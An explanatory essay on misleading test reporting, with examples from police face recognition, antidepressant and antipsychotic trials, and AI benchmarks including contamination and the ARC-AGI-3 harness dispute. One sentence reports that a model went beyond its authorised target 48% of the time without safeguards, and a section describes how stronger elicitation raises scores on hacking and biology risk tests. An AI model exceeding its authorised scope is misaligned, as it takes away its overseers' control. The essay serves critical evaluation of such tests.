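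The formula is still accurate enough to show that the 0.0006 came from a setting no police force could use. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a watchlist of 2,000 faces would produce a false alert for about 86% of passers-by. The laboratory's results at threshold 55 imply a rate of about one in 100 million per comparison, some 100,000 times lower. Corsight's algorithm may treat groups just as evenly at that stricter setting, but the 0.0006 isn't enough to establish that.

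Subtraction also made the difference look small, because all four rates were small. Division shows that Black women had 2.2 times as many false matches as white women. NIST publishes a similar ratio, also from one-to-one matching, for a wider range of ages, sexes and regions of origin. Computer Weekly found that Corsight's ratio was 113, which ranked 22nd, while the best algorithm, from Idemia, had a ratio of 5. The reporters found nothing on NIST's website to support the 0.0006 figure or the claim that it was the lowest.

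Corsight replied that the facts in the article were "partial, manipulated and misleading", and that tests by NIST and others had proved its algorithms were the least biased in the industry on gender and ethnicity. When the reporters asked which facts were wrong, it did not specify. Essex Police said its contract required its supplier to ensure sufficient testing. It also said that its testing with Cambridge was continuing and that the National Physical Laboratory had recently agreed to run further tests over the summer.

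In its earlier assessment, the force had also taken a threshold from a test of another company's product. It promised to use 0.6 or above because the National Physical Laboratory had found that false positives were evenly spread across groups at that level in NEC's software. Each developer has its own scale, so users of Corsight's software can learn very little from that result.

### The "#1" claim

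Corsight also took part in a 2022 contest run by the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested matching software on images from several camera systems in busy conditions. Jennings cites a correct identification rate of 99.8% overall and more than 99.3% for every skin tone group. Both figures are far above the two later results for Essex, but the software, cameras and setting had all changed by then.

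Corsight claimed in its marketing that "no matter how you look at it, Corsight is ranked #1", and listed dark-skinned, Asian and female faces among the categories it led. The department told IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance equipment, that it did not know what the claim referred to, and that the contest's rules required companies to clear such claims with the department first. IPVM noted that several other companies had done about as well. When most entrants score close to 100% on a test, the products can be identified as good but are hard to rank.

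Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch raised a more basic objection with Computer Weekly, which also published the department's response. The contest checked for bias in correct identifications but not whether some groups suffered more false matches. A false match can lead to a police stop, whereas a person the system fails to recognise can walk on. Corsight did not respond to the reporters' questions about the contest.

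### Patients who never enter the trial

A drug trial's entry criteria can exclude most of the people who will later take the drug. *Are Subjects in Pharmacological Treatment Trials of Depression Representative of Patients in Routine Clinical Practice?* (Zimmerman, Mattia and Posternak, 2002) applied the usual criteria of antidepressant trials to 346 depressed patients at an ordinary outpatient practice. Only 41 would have qualified. The criteria would have excluded the others for bipolar or psychotic depression, an anxiety disorder, a drug or alcohol problem, suicidal thoughts, or symptoms that were too mild.

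Wisniewski, Rush, Nierenberg and colleagues (2009) measured how much patient selection affects results in *Can Phase III Trial Results of Antidepressant Medications Be Generalized to Clinical Practice?* They used a large, publicly funded American study that had accepted a broad range of patients and treated all of them with the antidepressant citalopram. Of 2,855 patients, 22% would have met the entry criteria of a typical company trial. Among these eligible patients, 34% recovered fully, compared with 25% of the rest. A report on the eligible patients alone would have made recovery look over a third more likely than it was for the other patients.

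That comparison doesn't prove that citalopram helped the eligible patients more, because they might have recovered more often even without it. Most trials address this by giving some patients a placebo or another drug. If healthier patients do better in both groups, the difference between the groups may barely change. A product's raw percentage score on a test set has no comparison group, so it rises with the share of easy cases.

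Sponsors can also remove patients after they have tried the drug. In a run-in period, everyone takes the treatment for a few weeks, and only those who tolerate it go on to the main trial. *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer, Desai and colleagues, 2014) reported a Novartis-funded trial of the company's drug sacubitril-valsartan. About 10,500 patients began the run-in, taking the older drug enalapril and then the new one, and 8,442 went on to the comparison. Many of the others had left because of side effects. The paper described the run-in, and the design is reasonable for studying patients who tolerate the drug, since doctors do stop a drug when a patient can't tolerate it. But the side-effect rates in the main trial understate the risk for someone starting the drug.

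### Two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission

A company can advertise a narrow test result as if it applied broadly. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing in which the tool was right about 53% of the time on general-purpose text, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss if half the texts came from an AI.

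The FTC alleged that Workado told customers its developers had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Even if the 98% accuracy figure was correct for academic text, the detector could still be useless on a blog post, and Workado was selling it to people who had other kinds of text to check. The settlement bars the company from advertising an accuracy figure without reliable evidence.

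In December 2024, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software and advertised it as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used photos of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them by computer. That allegation concerned training data, but adding altered copies of the same faces to a test set would also make it look larger and more varied than it is, while adding little information about how the software handles different people.

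### When the questions leak into training

Developers of AI language models train them on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available, sometimes with the answers. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) tested whether models had already seen the problems in MATH-500, a widely used mathematics benchmark. Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of the text of each of the 500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, filled in the missing 40% word for word in more than half the cases, while a comparable model from Meta did so in about 4%. When given problems that had appeared after its release, Alibaba's model completed none of them. It could not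 have guessed the exact wording of so many MATH-500 problems, so it had almost certainly seen them before.

The leak had already misled other researchers. Several groups had reported the surprising result that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their training rewarded them at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, and the model improved steadily only when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards had probably raised the earlier scores by prompting the model to recall problems it had memorised.

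SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs for a model to fix. Both the code and the original fixes are public. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because leading models, including its own, could reproduce the original fixes for some of the bugs.

OpenAI had earlier left out some of these tasks. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on 477 of the 500 tasks. It said that the other 23 would not run on its computers, and that counting them all as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. For GPT-5, released that August, it reported 74.9% on 477 tasks, while Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on the missing 23 tasks, so readers could not tell from these figures which model had done better.

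### When a narrow test is legitimate

Every test leaves some cases out, and a narrow test is often the right one. *Explanatory and Pragmatic Attitudes in Therapeutical Trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) distinguishes trials that test whether a treatment has a biological effect from those that help a doctor choose between treatments. It makes sense to test for a biological effect in similar patients who take every dose, because variation between them could hide the effect, but a trial meant to guide doctors' choices needs the patients they actually see.

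The National Physical Laboratory had a comparable reason for its design. One of its main aims was to find out whether the software treated demographic groups differently. If some walkers had been looking at their phones, differences in their behaviour might have been mistaken for differences in how the software treated them. In a footnote, the laboratory acknowledges that people in a real crowd hide their faces, by accident or on purpose, and explains that it was interested in the faces the system could process. Reusing the 2022 video also let it test Corsight's software on the same footage as NEC's.

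The result became misleading when others repeated it without the test conditions. Jennings writes that the software "will identify 89% of all persons present". The laboratory measured only how often the software recognised people who had agreed to keep their eyes off their phones, on sunny days, from studio photos taken the same day. The force's real watchlists include custody photos that may be years old and pictures supplied by the families of missing people. Jennings's summary of the Cambridge results also does not give the 50.7% figure.

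A developer can defend a narrow test if it makes an equally narrow claim and excludes cases for reasons unrelated to how the product performed on them. For example, it can fairly exclude blurred photos if it applied that rule to every photo before running the software, but not if it looked for blurred photos among the failures. The difference is hard to check from outside because the developer's report could say "the photo was too blurred to use" in either case.

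Hard tests can mislead too. If the vans in Chelmsford had badly placed cameras, the 50.7% result would understate what Corsight's software can do in a well-run deployment. Separate results for sunny and dull days, and for recent and old photos, would let a police force look up the results for the conditions it expects. A single average across easy and hard conditions could still mislead, because it would depend on the proportion of each.

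### Who was left out, and which task was tested

The first warning sign is an exclusion with no count or reason given. A careful developer reports the number of cases at the start and at the end, what happened to the others, and when they decided to drop them. A reader can then work out the lowest possible score by counting every excluded case as a failure. If a product got 475 out of 500 cases right, for an advertised accuracy of 95%, but the developer had dropped another 100, its accuracy on all 600 could be as low as 79%.

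Some cases are missing from a test because nobody collected them, so no table records their exclusion. The Clearview panel, for example, never collected any blurred surveillance photos. To find such gaps, the reader has to list the people or situations the product will handle in use and check the test description for each one. For a language model, the list should include questions written after its training ended.

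The second sign is that the product was tested on a different task from the one advertised. Labels such as "face recognition" or "AI detection" cover several tasks, so it helps to restate the result in full, including the inputs and the decision the product had to make. For example, "the software compared two photos and decided whether they showed the same person" does not describe a camera searching a crowd. When a report gives a figure without naming the task, the organisation that ran the test may be able to supply it. Computer Weekly asked NIST and learned what the 0.0006 figure measured.

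## Comparing against weakened rivals or under unequal settings

A developer can test a mediocre product on realistic cases and still make it look strong by choosing a weak comparator, the term researchers use for the rival drug, model or method in a test. It can also weaken a strong comparator by running it badly.

### Rival drugs at the wrong dose

Smith (2005), in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies*, listed eight ways for drug companies to get the trial results they want. He admitted that it took him almost 25 years of editing for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, to notice what was happening. In three of these methods, a company tests its drug against a treatment it knows to be inferior, against too low a dose of a competitor's drug, or against too high a dose.

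A low dose makes the rival look less effective, and a high dose makes it look less safe. Suppose that a new drug and its rival have these effects (the numbers are invented):

| | Patients who improve | Patients who develop a tremor |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 52% | 15% |
| Rival, half the proper dose | 45% | 5% |
| Rival, proper dose | 60% | 10% |
| Rival, double the proper dose | 61% | 30% |

At its proper dose, the rival drug is both more effective and safer. But the company can run a trial against half that dose and advertise its own drug as more effective, or run one against double the dose and advertise it as safer. Both trials could be large, carefully run and accurately reported. Smith noted that industry-funded studies were technically as good as other studies, and often better. He thought companies got favourable results by asking the "right" questions. Peer reviewers are badly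 placed to notice this because they judge how well a trial answered its question.

### Antipsychotics that beat each other

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. A company that made one of the drugs had wholly or partly funded 32 of them, and 30 of those had an abstract. Two physicians read the 30 abstracts with the drug names and doses masked, and rated which drug came out ahead. They agreed on every abstract, and the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of them, or 90%.

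One innocent explanation, that companies pay only for trials they have good reason to expect to win, can't fully explain these results, because rival companies ran trials of the same two drugs and each tended to win its own. Of 21 reports on such pairs, 18 favoured the sponsor's drug. Opposite verdicts can both be right if one trial gives more weight to symptoms and the other to side effects, but a doctor who reads only one will still be misled about which drug is better overall.

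Heres and colleagues also read the full reports for possible sources of bias, and found several in the doses. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without working any better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some trials. Competitors consistently used more, and several allowed up to 12 mg. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out the most effective dose of 20 mg. Others gave clozapine at an average of less than 400 mg to patients whom other drugs had failed, although such patients had done well on 600 or even 900 mg.

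A short trial can also favor olanzapine, which may reach its full effect sooner because doctors don't have to raise its dose in steps, as they do with risperidone and clozapine. Reports rarely stated whether the trial had excluded people who had already failed to respond to the older drug. Including them would put that drug at a disadvantage.

Heres and colleagues described most of these biases as subtle and wrote that they had no proof that any of them had changed a result. The earliest trials began before the evidence on risperidone doses was available, and many trials followed the rival manufacturer's package insert. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found consistent differences between the drugs. For example, olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone, and risperidone more than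 quetiapine. Allowing for sponsorship and dose changed these results little. Part of the 90% may therefore come from how the sponsors worded their abstracts and which outcomes they stressed. The economist Tamar Oostrom later found that psychiatric drugs look better in trials their makers fund, even when the trials compare the same drugs.

A fair dose is hard to choose even when no company sponsors the trial. CATIE, a large trial of antipsychotics funded by the US government, also drew criticism over dosing. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, olanzapine did relatively well at a typical dose of about 20 mg a day. Psychiatrists generally consider that equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, but patients on ziprasidone typically took about 113 mg. Some critics attributed olanzapine's advantage to this difference.

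### Placebos and margins

A placebo is the weakest comparator. If 40% of patients improve on a placebo, the new drug in the table beats it by 12 percentage points, and the company can truthfully report that the drug works. But a doctor who already prescribes the rival, which helps 60%, needs to know how the new drug compares with the rival. Regulators have a good reason to ask for placebo groups, because when two drugs do equally well and nobody took a placebo, it's hard to tell whether both worked or neither did. Some trials include the new drug, the rival and a placebo, so researchers can test both whether the new drug works and how it compares with the rival.

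A company can also run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that its drug is not much worse than the rival. This is reasonable if the drug is cheaper or gentler. The company decides beforehand how much worse is acceptable, an amount called the margin. Suppose the rival lowers patients' symptom scores by 20 points on average, and the company sets a margin of 8 points. In the trial, the new drug lowers scores by 17 points, 3 fewer than the rival, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 1 point better. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the company can call its drug non-inferior. If it had set a margin of 5 points, it could not have made that claim from the same data.

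A wide margin is easier to meet, and it also makes the trial cheaper, because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the margin. Doubling the margin cuts that number to about a quarter. Heres and colleagues found two trials that counted a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect, a standard they thought very debatable. In the example above, that would be about 12 of the 20 points. But patients on a placebo often improve too, and if they improved by 11 points, a drug barely better than a placebo could meet that standard in a large enough trial.

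Skipping the margin is worse. Smith's list includes trials too small to show a difference from a competitor. Suppose 30 of 50 patients recover on the rival and 23 of 50 on the new drug. The difference is not statistically significant, and a careless writer might say in the abstract that the drugs performed similarly, even though the data are compatible with the new drug being 33 percentage points worse.

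### Attempts, tools and time in AI tests

An AI model's score depends on how the tester runs it, much as a drug's effect depends on the dose. Elicitation means drawing performance out of a model through the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, the number of attempts and the computing time. A prompt that explains the required format prevents right answers from being marked wrong. A model that can run code can use it for long calculations. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can pay for more of it. On a long task, the score also depends on how much of its earlier work the model can still access. Developers call the software that manages all this a harness.

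The number of attempts is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a test has 100 questions of three kinds, and a model tries each one 64 times. On the hardest questions, it usually gives the same wrong answer.

| Questions | Chance of being right on each attempt | Expected score, one attempt | Score, most common answer of 64 | Score, any of 64 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 90% | 54 | 60 | 60 |
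| 20 medium | 70% | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 hard | 10% | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| All 100 | | 70 | 80 | 100 |

The developer could truthfully report 70% for a single attempt, 80% for the most common answer among 64 attempts, or practically 100% if a problem counts as solved when any attempt is right. The last figure is useful only if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can pick out the right answer. Choosing the most common answer needs no checker, but it uses 64 times as much computation as a single attempt. A rival that scored 75% on one attempt would be the better model on equal terms, but would look worse beside the 80%.

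In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart comparing its new model, Grok 3, with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Grok 3 scored 93% and o3-mini-high 87%, but xAI had used Grok 3's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question and left out the equivalent score for o3-mini-high. Wiggers (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* that Grok 3's first attempts scored lower than o3-mini-high's. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Wiggers noted that those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another.

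### One model, 70.3% and 100%

A more recent dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. It reached that score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company.

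Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On equal terms, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 percentage points. If OpenAI's 100% is set beside Anthropic's 81.2%, OpenAI leads by 19.

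That kind of mismatch had already spread in September, when OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and news outlets compared this with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 99.9% came from the adapted harness and the 7.8% from the standard one, and admitted that TNW had printed the comparison without saying so. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times its predecessor's score.

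The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. Extra computing doesn't explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. With its reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% on the adapted harness, far above its best score on the standard one.

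OpenAI had argued for the change in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

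According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same approach for every company to make comparisons fair. But a shared harness can suit one company's models better than another's. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

The 70.3% is the right figure for ranking models from different companies, because they all faced the same interface. It also partly reflects how well a model manages its own notes. The 100% is more useful to a customer who plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's interface with those settings on. It shows what the whole product can do on games of this kind, but not whether a rival with its own harness would do as well.

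Other models can gain just as much. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI models, reported that its harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 99% on the public games with two Claude models, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluations were also self-run, since both groups were testing their own harnesses. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule, but a reader who saw only the 99% would not know that it combined results from two models.

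In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model running on a single graphics card. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though on a different set of games and with some extra training. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

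### When a low score flatters

AI companies also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers benefit from low scores on these tests, so they have less reason to draw out a model's full abilities. A company that spends weeks finding the best harness for a puzzle benchmark gains nothing commercially from doing the same for a weapons test, and weak elicitation makes its model look safer.

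A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. If a model completes a hacking task on 5% of attempts, a test with one attempt per task makes it look nearly harmless. An attacker who can try 50 times, and can see when an attempt has worked, has a 92% chance of success. In *Project Naptime*, Google security researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024) gave a model a debugger, other tools and more attempts on Meta's tests of whether models can exploit a common type of memory bug. This raised the best published score from 5% to 100%.

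OpenAI faced criticism on this ground over the system card for o3-mini, a model it released in January 2025. In 2023, the company had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to be good at a particular misuse. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025), a *Financial Times* article, reported that the card described an older model, GPT-4o, which could do one biological task only after fine-tuning. OpenAI had not reported how o3-mini would score after the same fine-tuning. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that skipping such tests could mean underestimating the worst risks.

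OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and similar methods, and that it was confident its approach was the best it could manage and that its reports were transparent about it. The card also described its results as a lower bound on what the model could do. This reply is partly persuasive, because outsiders could not freely retrain o3-mini, so a fine-tuned version would have been more dangerous than anything a customer could use. But a lower bound does little to show that a model stays below a danger threshold. That August, OpenAI showed that it could run the stronger test. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, which anyone could then retrain, it fine-tuned the larger one for biology and hacking, and reported that the model still fell short of the company's "high" risk level.

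Unequal settings can also skew a safety comparison in the developer's favour. According to the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while Astra did so in 0% of cases. It is unclear from that sentence whether Astra also ran without these safeguards, which are the extra protections on the version customers use. If Astra had them, the comparison would attribute the safeguards' effect to the new model.

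### Giving each model its own best setup

A fair drug trial gives each drug at the dose that suits it. Comparing olanzapine and risperidone at 15 mg each would be unfair, because that is an ordinary dose of olanzapine but far too much risperidone. This suggests that a fair test of AI models would give each model the harness that suits it, rather than identical settings, and OpenAI has a point when it objects to tests that switch off features its customers use.

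The difficulty is deciding who looks for the best setup and how hard they look. A developer knows its own model well and has a strong incentive to keep tuning it, but may spend little time on a rival's. Tuning also has no natural limit, unlike a drug's dose, which is limited by worsening side effects. Engineers can keep improving a harness until the score mostly reflects their own work. Claude Opus 5's rise from 30% to nearly 100% is an extreme case.

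Giving each model its own best setup is therefore fair when every model gets comparable effort and budget, preferably from people who want it to win. Each company could submit a harness for its own model, and an outside body could run them all on unseen games with the same spending limit. Comparing OpenAI's 100% with Fable 5.2's 81.2% is unfair because OpenAI's model had its best setup and Fable 5.2 had the default. Until rivals have had the same chance to improve their setups, the standard harness gives the better ranking, even if it understates what every model can do.

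### Checking the comparator

Unequal settings often appear in a footnote or a chart's legend. For an AI model, readers can check whether the number of attempts, the tools, the reasoning level and the harness are the same for every bar. A missing score, such as the 64-answer score for o3-mini-high, can also indicate an unequal comparison. For a drug, the rival's dose should match both current treatment guidelines and its package insert, and the report should state whether the trial admitted patients for whom the rival had already failed.

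Readers also need to know who produced the rival's score. The developer may have tested the rival's model itself, copied the number from the rival's report or taken it from an outside tester. TNW reported that OpenAI changed five of its published figures after launching GPT-6 Astra. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said evaluation results usually vary by a few percentage points, but the first of those changes was 9.8 points. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up. Even so, readers have reason to check a developer's figure for a rival against the one the rival published.

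A comparator can also be out of date. Drug trials take years, so a company may choose the standard treatment and see it superseded before the trial ends, but an AI company can usually test against models released in the past few months. Some comparisons leave out competitors altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noticed that several of OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 showed only OpenAI models. The chart at the top of the announcement did include Fable 5.2, but it showed how expensive that model becomes at its maximum setting, and Mowshowitz could see no reason for this choice. Few customers would choose that setting, so it makes a poor comparison even though the model is current.

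## Leaving out false positives and the rarity of the target

A developer that tests on realistic cases and against a fair rival can still report its errors in a flattering way. It can leave out false positives, as the Clearview panel did by running no non-mated searches, or it can divide them by a very large number. Police forces that scan crowds with live face recognition are good examples of the second method. They buy their software instead of developing it, but a force reporting on its own trial has much the same reason to prefer the more flattering figure.

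### Working out precision

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, follows from the base rate (b), the true positive rate (t) and the false positive rate (f). If a system screens N people, bN of them are targets, and the system catches tbN of those. The other (1 − b)N are not targets, and the system wrongly flags f(1 − b)N of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

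The invented police force in the Clearview example had a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. With the same software, precision falls steeply as targets become rarer:

| Base rate | True positives per 100,000 people | False positives per 100,000 people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38,000 | 3,000 | 93% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

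When targets are rare, nearly everyone screened is a non-target, so precision depends on how the base rate times the true positive rate compares with the false positive rate. If the two are equal, about half the flags are right. A false positive rate of 0.1% is excellent when one person in ten is a target, but poor when one in 100,000 is. If a developer publishes an accurate false positive rate without the base rate, a buyer can't work out how many of the flags will be wrong.

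### The same false alert rate, with very different precision

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported an "exceptionally low false alert rate" of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025. The London force had scanned more than three million faces, with 10 false alerts. Working out precision also requires the total number of alerts, which POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives as 2,077, so 2,067 were true.

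British Transport Police began their own pilot at London stations in February 2026. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper *Metro* that the force had scanned over 330,000 faces by June and received one alert, which was false. The false alert rate per face was also about 0.0003%.

Two other British trials had similar rates. During the Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, the system scanned more than 470,000 faces and raised one false alert. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports 61 alerts and one error in Essex Police's deployments up to February 2025.

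| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | about 3.1 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 99.5% |
| Met, Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | at least 174 | 1 | 0.0002% | at least 99.4% |
| Essex Police | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 98.4% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0% |

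(The Croydon figures assume that each arrest followed a correct alert. Statewatch's *England* notes that the Met had not released the full evaluation of that pilot.)

The railway trial had a lower rate of true alerts than the others. The Met got one for about every 1,500 faces, and at that rate British Transport Police would have had about 220. The software is unlikely to be the main reason, because British Transport Police use an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that the Met had also commissioned tests of. The railway watchlist may have been much narrower. Transport for London (2026) describes the targets as "high harm" offenders, including people wanted for sexual offences, robbery and knife crime. The Met also sends its vans mostly to places it classes as crime hotspots, where people on its list are more likely to walk past. The station cameras may also have missed people they should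 have recognised, and the published figures are not enough to rule this out.

By August, the trial had scanned over half a million faces and still produced only one alert, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The false alert rate per face had therefore improved from 0.0003% to 0.0002%, although the trial had found nobody. Any force can lower that rate by scanning more people who aren't on its list.

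Big Brother Watch called the result a "100% fail rate", which is arithmetically correct but based on a single alert. Even if half of all alerts at those stations were right in the long run, the first would still have a 50% chance of being wrong.

### What the newer records add

The Metropolitan Police publishes a log of every deployment. The rows of *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which covers 6 January to 16 October, add up to 17 false alerts out of 2,878, from about 4.65 million faces. That is a false alert rate of 0.0004% per face and a precision of 99.4%, so the previous year's result was not a fluke.

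The log has separate columns for true alerts that the force confirmed and those it did not, presumably because nobody checked the person's identity. About 50 alerts are in the unconfirmed column. Even if all of them were wrong, precision would still be close to 98%. The per-face rates are less reliable. For a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October, the log gives one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008%. The correct figure is 0.008%, a hundred times higher, but both are so small that the error is easy to overlook.

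Police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial of live facial recognition in October 2026. WA Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* lists 292 alerts, "including 9 incorrect alerts (0.00065%)", and presents this as a sign of high accuracy. In fact, 3.08% of the alerts were incorrect. The printed percentage is nine out of 1,380,882 faces, even though it appears right after the number of alerts. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) set the two rates side by side, and according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), Civil Liberties Australia disputes the way police calculated theirs. The police could have reported the precision of 97%, which is still good.

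### The 2019 dispute over the Met's trials

The choice of denominator mattered much more when the technology was worse. The Met ran ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019 and calculated an error rate of about 0.1% by dividing the number of errors by the number of faces scanned. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) reached a very different figure. Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, had watched the last six deployments from the control rooms and on the street.

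Fussey and Murray analysed 42 matches. Officers looked at the pictures and dismissed 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had been wrong about 14 and right about eight. Fussey and Murray therefore wrote that eight of 42 matches, or 19%, were verifiably correct. Some of the four people who got away may also have been correct matches. If all four were, the figure would be 29%.

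The two error rates can describe the same events. If a system scans 34,000 faces and raises 42 alerts, 34 of them wrong, its error rate is 0.1% per face and 81% per alert. Someone deciding whether to walk past the van wants the rate per face, which is the risk that the system will flag an innocent passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert. Someone judging how the police treat the public might prefer the rate per stop. In 2019, officers had the wrong person in 14 of 22 stops.

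The Met has improved on both measures since then. Its false alerts per face have fallen more than 250-fold, from about 0.1% to 0.0004%, and its precision has risen from 19–29% to over 99%. The local news site South West Londoner found in the deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The force now does its own counting, which outsiders did in 2019, but an error in the unconfirmed column could not account for a change this large.

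The Met still sometimes blurs the two measures. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes a statement from August 2025 that in 2024 "only 1 in more than 33,000 potential matches" had proved inaccurate. The 33,000 must be faces, because the system raised only about 2,000 alerts in the year to September 2025, but a reader would take a "potential match" to be an alert.

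### What zero errors prove

Sussex Police said in January 2026 that their system had been "100 percent" accurate. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the system scanned 180,000 faces over three months and produced 61 alerts, all of them correct.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound on p.

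For Sussex, 3/61 is about 5%, so the record is compatible with one alert in 20 being wrong. Essex Police also had 61 alerts, one of them false, which gives a precision of 98.4%. If the Sussex system had the same precision, it would still get 61 correct alerts in a row about 36% of the time. The difference between "100 percent" and 98.4% is therefore no evidence that the Sussex system is better.

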